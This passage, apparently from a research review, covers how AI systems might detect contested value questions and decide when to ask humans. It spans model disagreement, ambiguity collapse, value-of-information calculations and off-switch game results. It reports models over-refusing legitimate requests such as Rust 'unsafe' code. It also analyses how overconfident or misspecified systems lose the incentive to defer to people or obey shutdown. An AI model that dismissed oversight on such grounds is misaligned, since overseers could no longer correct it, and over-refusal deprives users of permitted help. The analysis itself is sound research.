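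Disagreement is still a rough guide, since about 95 per cent of the high-disagreement requests had at least one answer that passed. The judges' verdicts are also uncertain, as their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found that many of the differences between judges came from reading the spec differently, so those differences can also help locate unclear rules.

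The method detects gaps in written rules more directly than gaps in human values because it checks the answers against the rules. Either kind of gap can occur without the other. Suppose a developer's rules plainly required an assistant to summarise any text a user provides. Models that followed this rule would all summarise the teenager's messages, and comparing them would reveal no disagreement, even if parents were divided over the right response. Rules may also be unclear about a request that nobody would dispute.

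Models can also disagree because some of them have made a mistake. One user asked for code that used the "unsafe" feature of Rust, a normal part of that programming language. Several larger models refused, apparently because they mistook the request for a security risk, while smaller models complied. The disagreement was useful to the developers, who could correct the refusals, but it involved no question of values for people to decide.

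Agreement among models is even weaker evidence about people's values. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged every refusal because of the spec's instruction to present perspectives from across the range of opinion. Whether or not the judges were right, the models' agreement did not show that the rules settled the matter.

Similarly trained models do not answer independently of one another. Twelve people chosen at random from a population split 60 to 40 would all agree only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but 12 models that have each learned to give the majority's answer would agree every time. Developers also train on overlapping text and use similar methods to make models helpful and harmless, so the models may share leanings that most people don't have. The four models that agreed closely in MoralChoice came from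 three companies. Developers can use disagreement between models to find requests that deserve a closer look, but they have little reason to skip a request because the models agree on it.

### Ambiguity collapse

A model can also settle a dispute without showing that there was one. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model encounters a word with several legitimate readings and settles on one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about its meaning. For example, a manager asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or working well with colleagues, but the model may name an applicant without mentioning this.

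An American judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted a chatbot during an insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The chatbot said it does and explained why. With other prompts, it gave the opposite answer. Each reply read like a statement of what the word means, although the case was in court because people disagreed about its meaning.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write about ambiguous words, among which they count vague ones, but a choice can be clear even when the words for it are not. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or financial damage, but putting poison in a reservoir is harmful on any reasonable reading. Conversely, everyone understands the dying mother's request, but people disagree about how to answer it. Ambiguity collapse therefore matters most here when the decision depends on how the words are read, as the manager's does.

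People and institutions also settle on single readings, and a model often has to choose one to be useful. The paper argues that models differ because one system may answer the same question for very many people, who often treat its reply as final. A chatbot also usually offers no procedure like a court's, where someone can appeal against the reasons given. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often collapse occurs or how much harm it does.

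In an earlier experiment, several models applied the same written principles to a set of scenarios. When the principle was about humanity's benefit, they disagreed on 85 per cent of the scenarios. The experimenters proposed making such principles more precise or restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead think the disagreement shows that reasonable people could apply the principle differently. They add that it might be worse if every model agreed, because the shared reading would look like the only possible one. Both sides may be right about different cases, since some principles are badly worded and others name a goal that people dispute.

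In one remedy they describe, a content-moderation system judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and, if the verdicts differ, sends the post to the people who write the policy. Libert and colleagues treat the same kind of inconsistency as a defect. Differing verdicts are a less useful signal if rewording also often changes the verdict in clear cases.

The example of 1,000 choices, 55 of them unsettled, shows why. Suppose rewording changes a model's verdict on half of the unsettled choices and on 10 per cent of the settled ones. The system would ask about 122 choices, about 27 or 28 of them unsettled. That is better than the 10 out of 100 that a perfect novelty detector achieved in the same example. But if rewording also changed the verdict on half of the settled choices, the system would do no better than asking at random.

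### Testing novelty and disagreement separately

A model that reacts to wording may also react to strangeness. To find out whether it recognises contested choices or merely unfamiliar ones, researchers would have to vary the two properties independently. Suppose someone invents a headset that records dreams as text. Four requests to an assistant could then form one set:

| | Uncontested | Contested |
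|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Summarise my own messages | Summarise my teenager's messages |
| **Novel** | Summarise my own dreams | Summarise my teenager's dreams |

The test would need many such sets on different topics, because otherwise a model could pass by reacting to the word "teenager". Some sets should reverse the pattern, for example with a parent who wants a summary of a teenager's published school essay, a request few people would object to.

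The labels in the table are guesses, so researchers would have to survey people. They would need far more than three people per request, because small groups often agree even when the public is divided. They should also explain the relevant facts before asking. To make sure that a request is novel, they could describe technology that does not yet exist and check that nothing similar appears in public text. They would also need to keep the requests private, because a published test can end up in the training data of later models.

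The model should be free to carry out the request, refuse it, or say that people disagree and ask who should decide. Researchers could then measure how well its responses separate contested requests from uncontested ones, separately for familiar and novel requests.

A single score for the whole test could be badly misleading, because a detector that responds only to novelty can still score well. Imagine a test with 100 familiar requests, 10 of them contested, and 100 novel requests, 90 of them contested. A detector that flags every novel request and no familiar one gets an AUROC of 0.90, because most of the contested requests are novel. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, within the familiar requests and within the novel ones.

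Separate scores would also reveal a model that recognises only familiar disputes. Suppose a model asks about 5 per cent of familiar uncontested requests and 60 per cent of familiar contested ones, but about 60 per cent of novel requests whether or not they are contested. It can identify familiar disputes, perhaps because its training text contains arguments about them, but it asks about new requests only because they are new.

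Parts of the existing tests would be useful in this design. Researchers could write several wordings of each request, as Libert and colleagues did, and add irrelevant passages like those Shaw and colleagues used. A model that recognises a dispute should still recognise it after these changes. Researchers could also add versions in which there is no dispute, perhaps because the teenager asked for the summary, and check that the model stops raising it.

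However, MoralChoice does not control for how familiar its scenarios are, MoReBench contains only dilemmas, and Libert and colleagues varied wording, stakes and resolution but not novelty. Good results on any of these tests would not show that a model can recognise a new dispute, such as one about beings engineered to want servitude.

The cell for novel, contested requests would be the hardest to label. People who have just heard of a dream-recording headset may answer quickly, then change their minds a week later after discussing it with their teenagers. Researchers could ask the same people again after they have had time to think, and separately analyse the requests on which opinion shifted. A model that correctly predicted the first answers to those requests could still be wrong about whether people disagree on reflection.

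## When a value question is worth putting to a human

A model that recognised every contested request would still have to decide which ones to raise with a person, because each question takes up someone's time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when AI agents should ask for clarification, treats this as a special case of deciding whether information is worth obtaining before acting, a problem that Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966) analysed.

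The *value of information* is the expected value of the best act after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best act now. If U(a) is how good act a would be and y is the answer, then

VOI = E_y[max_a E(U(a) | y)] − max_a E(U(a)).

The system asks if this exceeds the cost of asking, measured in the same units.

### Three cases

Suppose a system can act or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0. It has two hypotheses about what people value, and someone can tell it which is true.

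In the first case, an assistant is deciding whether to summarise a teenager's messages for a parent. It gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the summary is worth +10, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it is a betrayal worth −30. Writing the summary now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. If the assistant asks first, it will write the summary only if the first hypothesis is true, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking adds 3 because it prevents a loss of 30 one time in ten.

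In the second case, a robot is deciding whether to water its owner's plants. The owner may love them, which makes watering worth +10, or may like them only a little, which makes it worth +4. Both are equally likely, so the expected value of watering is +7. The robot will water the plants whatever the owner says, so asking has no value.

The third case is the same as the first, except that the assistant is overconfident. Nearly all the similar requests in its training data were labeled "comply", so it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.999 when 0.9 would be right.

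| Value of acting | Probability of the first value | Act now | Know first | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −30 | 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| +10 or +4 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| +10 or −30 | 0.999 (mistaken) | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.03 |

If a question costs 0.5, the system asks only in the first case.

Value of information handles the first two cases well. A system that chose questions by information gain would ask about the plants, because the robot has a full bit of uncertainty about them and the assistant has only 0.47 bits about the messages. Value of information also gives no reason to ask about harmless novelty. Every plausible hypothesis about the owner's wishes puts the orange mug in the cupboard, however unusual its colour.

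It can also distinguish a town where nobody cares about the teenager's messages from one where people care intensely and disagree, but only if the system has data on how strongly people feel, which ordinary preference comparisons don't record.

The figure of 3 is for an adviser who is always right. If the adviser is right nine times in ten under either hypothesis, the answer is worth 1.8. If the adviser is right only three times in four, the answer is worth 0, because acting would still be at least as good as doing nothing even after a "no".

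The result also depends on the units. In the canteen's choice between stunning fish and giving to a food bank, knowing which moral view was correct would be worth 14 on the original scores and 2.4 on the rescaled ones. If the penalty for asking is 5 on either scale, the canteen's system asks a human only when it uses the original scores.

### When a human can block the act

The third case shows the main weakness of the criterion, which is that the system calculates the value of an answer from its own beliefs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found the same dependence in a model of whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or block it. If the human always blocks harmful acts and only those, the robot's incentive to wait is

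min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]},

where U is the value of the act to the human. In the first case above, this is the smaller of 9 and 3, which is again the value of the answer.

The incentive is never negative with such a human, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. But it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. An agent that has learned only the goal of reaching the right-hand wall would have no incentive to ask about the coin.

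If the human makes mistakes, waiting for permission can be worse than asking for advice. Suppose the human is right only 70 per cent of the time in the first case. The assistant can ignore unreliable advice, so getting it doesn't lower the expected value, apart from the effort of asking. Letting that human decide would lower it from 6 to 5.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

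Dismissing the toddler is sensible, but a system that is confidently wrong would use the same reasoning to dismiss a human who is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when humans are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

### Paying to learn the reward

Researchers have built the criterion into several learning systems. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first a 2016 workshop paper), an agent observes its reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. In principle it should do so whenever the expected value of the observation exceeds the penalty, but that value is hard to calculate even in simple problems.

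Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent that values observations one at a time stops observing too early, because a single observation usually doesn't change which option looks best and so seems to have little or no value. Their alternative estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent observes if their total cost is small enough compared with what it expects to lose by committing now. In tests on simple choice problems, this rule never quite beat the best rival at a given observation cost, but it was more reliable across different costs.

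Krueger and colleagues also tested agents that move through a series of states. Some states are unavoidable, like the opening position in chess, so learning their reward cannot improve any decision. Agents that estimated the value of information did better than the alternatives in an environment with many such states, but in another environment they asked too often and did worse. The researchers call the work preliminary and warn against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation.

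An answer is worth more if the system can reuse it. If the same hypothesis holds for 1,000 requests like the one in the third case, the answer is worth 30 instead of 0.03, and even the overconfident assistant should ask once. Reuse helps a widely used system when a question has one answer for everybody, but not when each family needs its own answer.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a way for a robot to ask a person about their preferences while it works. The robot first learns how to act under many possible sets of preferences, then tracks how probable each set is as it works. At each step, it considers pairs of actions it could ask the person to compare and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks the question with the highest estimate if that estimate passes a threshold.

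In a simulated driving task, the car was held up behind a slower one and could not move left. An aggressive driver might overtake on the right and a cautious one might slow down, so the car asked which the person preferred. Twenty-two people each drove with this method and with two others, one that asked at random and one that asked when the estimated value of the best action was very uncertain. Myers and colleagues compare the last method to an existing novelty trigger.

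| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Asked at the important points" (out of 7)** | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| **"Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7)** | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| **Difference from preferred speed** | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| **Questions** | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| **Repeated questions** | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The uncertainty method mostly asked the same question at consecutive steps, probably because the answers left its uncertainty above the threshold. Of the five ratings people gave, only the one about important points was significantly better for the value-of-information method than for the uncertainty method.

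Myers and colleagues set the threshold in this method to produce the number of questions they want, not by measuring the burden of asking. A developer who raises it whenever users complain will get a system that more often fails to ask when it should.

### Asking only what could change the plan

A system may be able to ask a fixed number of questions, in which case it only has to choose the best ones. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, start with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four foods, and the robot has time for only a few moves. Two routes might be best, and both pass the cherry but not the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn all the person's tastes equally well would ask about all four foods.

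The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It samples reward functions that fit the answers so far, and finds a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that would reveal most about that difference.

This method still uses information gain, but about which plan is better rather than about everything the person likes. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to travel along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the new method fell 2.4 points short of the best possible policy, while three standard methods fell 11.8 to 13.3 points short. Its model of the reward was accurate where accuracy affected the choice of policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

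The advantage was less consistent on eight standard robot-control tasks, where the method learned faster on average but on a few tasks did worse than choosing questions at random. It also took about 40 hours to run in the corridor test, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model learned this way may not suit other environments. For example, the robot that skipped the pear has not learned whether the person likes pears, so a new route past the pear tree would reopen the question. A developer who trains a system this way should let it keep asking questions after deployment.

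### Assistants that reason about whether to ask

Recent methods apply the criterion to language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The criterion matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when asking a question carried a high penalty.

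*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed method called REVOIR. When the user makes a request, a language model lists several possible meanings and gives each a weight. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's reply under each interpretation, and estimates how much each reply would improve its next response. The assistant asks the best question if doing so is worth more than acting at once, after subtracting a penalty for the messages.

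One test used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. With GPT-5.4-mini, two variants of the method were nearly as accurate as the original but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. One variant used information gain instead, and the other asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold.

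The accuracy advantage over other methods was smaller. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553 out of 1, depending on how many words it could use without penalty. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking. A method that generated 20 attempts and took a vote scored 0.564, though it used more than three times as much text.

The other test, ADAPT, gives an assistant cooking tasks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the result satisfies. Some methods had access to data about certain users, so the researchers tested the methods separately on those users and on new ones.

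| Method | Known users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and acting) | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of known users | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

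Asking two well-chosen questions therefore worked about as well as asking 22. REVOIR outperformed always asking only when it had examples of other users' preferences, so its lead does not come from the choice of questions alone.

How well the rule for asking worked also depended heavily on how REVOIR represented its hypotheses. The results in the table come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule but weighed complete sets of preferences against each other. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of preferences, no better than ReAct.

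More reasoning did not help language models find the criterion. When GPT-5.4-mini used ReAct with reasoning effort set above low, it asked very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose its answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

Asking is also less valuable if the user can correct a mistake afterwards, since the AI can then learn by acting too. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could do this. That is reasonable for a question about a film, but no correction is possible once a parent has read the summary or a person has died.

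Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users in these experiments. The method still did better than the alternatives, or about as well, when the simulated user dismissed one question in five, but the researchers consider tests with real users an important next step. They also note that REVOIR estimates the value of only one question at a time, the shortcut that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

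*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures whether a question was worth asking. Each task is an optimisation problem in which a person knows facts that the agent doesn't. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if the agent didn't learn a given fact, and the tasks also include "twin" facts that would not change the plan. This is a good test of whether agents can tell which facts affect the plan. However, the solver needs a correct statement of the problem, and developers cannot write one for a choice that people's values leave open.

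### When one person's answer changes little

Each of these assistants has one user, who knows what they want. Suppose instead that the developers want an assistant to handle the parent's request the way most people would think right. That goal is itself a decision about values. The assistant gives a probability of 0.9 that 60 per cent of people approve of the summary, in which case the summary is worth +10, and 0.1 that 40 per cent approve, in which case it is worth −30. As in the first case, knowing which percentage is correct would be worth 3.

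Now it asks one person, chosen at random, who objects. The probability of the first hypothesis falls only to

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.857.

The summary still has an expected value of about 4.3, so the assistant would write it. Asking one person is worth exactly 0 because neither answer can change what the assistant does. The assistant would decide against writing the summary only if it received at least three more objections than approvals.

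| People asked | Value of their answers |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 101 | about 2.8 |
| Everyone | 3 |

A system that estimates the value of one question at a time will never start this survey, even if the penalty per question is only 0.01 and asking 101 questions would be well worth it. It could avoid this mistake by estimating the value of a whole batch of questions together.

Once the system knows how people are divided, more opinions are worth almost nothing, just as they were under information gain. Under the formula, the system should then act on its best estimate without consulting anyone.

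Value of information measures only what an answer reveals, but some answers are decisions that change what the system may do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt the usual proof that information never has negative value. The proof assumes that a question changes only what the system knows, not the value of each act. This assumption fails when someone's answer waives a claim.

Suppose an assistant controls the music at a party, it is 11.30, and the neighbours have no agreed closing time. Continuing is worth +5 if they consent and −5 if they don't, and stopping is worth 0. The assistant predicts with 99 per cent confidence that they would consent. If it treats their consent as a fact to predict, continuing is worth 4.9 and asking first is worth 4.95, so asking adds only 0.05. But if continuing is acceptable only once the neighbours have agreed, continuing without asking is worth −5. The assistant's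 best option without asking is then to stop the music, so asking adds 4.95.

Both calculations use the same forecast, but one requires actual agreement, while the other requires only that agreement be likely. No amount of data about the neighbours' preferences can show which requirement is right. Developers would have to include the need for authority in the value they assign to each act, or treat it as a separate condition. They would also have to specify whose agreement counts.

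### Repairs for confident error

Suppose the overconfident assistant in the third case receives 1,000 such requests, and acting is harmful in 100 of them. If it never asks, it gains 900 × 10 − 100 × 30 = 6,000. If it asked every time, losing 0.5 per question, and always got the right answer, it would gain 900 × 10 − 1,000 × 0.5 = 8,500. It therefore loses 2,500 through false confidence.

Developers could require a minimum rate of asking, whatever the system believes. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* found that asking at random worked surprisingly well in CoinRun. If the assistant asks about a random 2 per cent of the 1,000 requests, the 20 questions cost 10 and prevent about two harmful acts, which saves 60, a small part of the 2,500.

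The larger benefit is that the answers test the assistant's confidence. If it is right to be 99.9 per cent confident, it has only about a 2 per cent chance of finding any harmful request among the 20, but at the true rate the chance is 88 per cent. Finding one or two harmful requests should therefore make it much less confident, and at 90 per cent confidence it would ask every time.

Random questions are a poor way to catch rare errors. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system that asks about a random 2 per cent of requests will miss it 49 times in 50. Random questions also interrupt people at arbitrary moments, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research showing that people take time to recover from badly timed interruptions. Developers could instead ask people to review a sample of past decisions, which interrupts no one but comes too late to prevent errors in that sample. With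 either method, a single "no" on a disputed question doesn't show that the system was wrong, so developers have to compare the split in people's answers with the split the system predicted.

Another repair is to widen the system's prior, for example by never letting the probability of the harmful hypothesis fall below 5 per cent. The answer in the third case is then worth at least 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the assistant asks. But if the same floor applies to the hypothesis that an orange mug in the cupboard would deeply upset the owner, the robot will ask about the mug too. Very large losses cause the same problem even when they are unlikely. A loss of 30,000 with a probability of one in 10,000 makes an answer worth 3, so a system that considers every imaginable disaster will ask about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A robot that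 is too certain has less reason to defer to people it considers irrational, but too much uncertainty makes it defer so often that it is of little use.

A wider prior also covers only the hypotheses on the system's list, so the system won't ask about the teenager's privacy if none of them includes it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in how programmers set up a system's possible rewards can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems that obey these commands even when much of this set-up is wrong. Programmers might achieve this by checking one small part of the system very carefully, though the simple ways of achieving it have their own difficulties.

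Developers could handle value questions similarly, with a fixed rule outside the calculation, such as never summarising one person's private messages for another without consulting somebody. The assistant would then ask even if it was certain that it should comply. Developers can write such rules for familiar disputes, which novelty detectors miss. The rules will sometimes produce needless questions, for instance when the teenager has already asked for the summary to be sent. They also cover only what their writers thought of, so a rule about private messages might not apply to a headset that records dreams.
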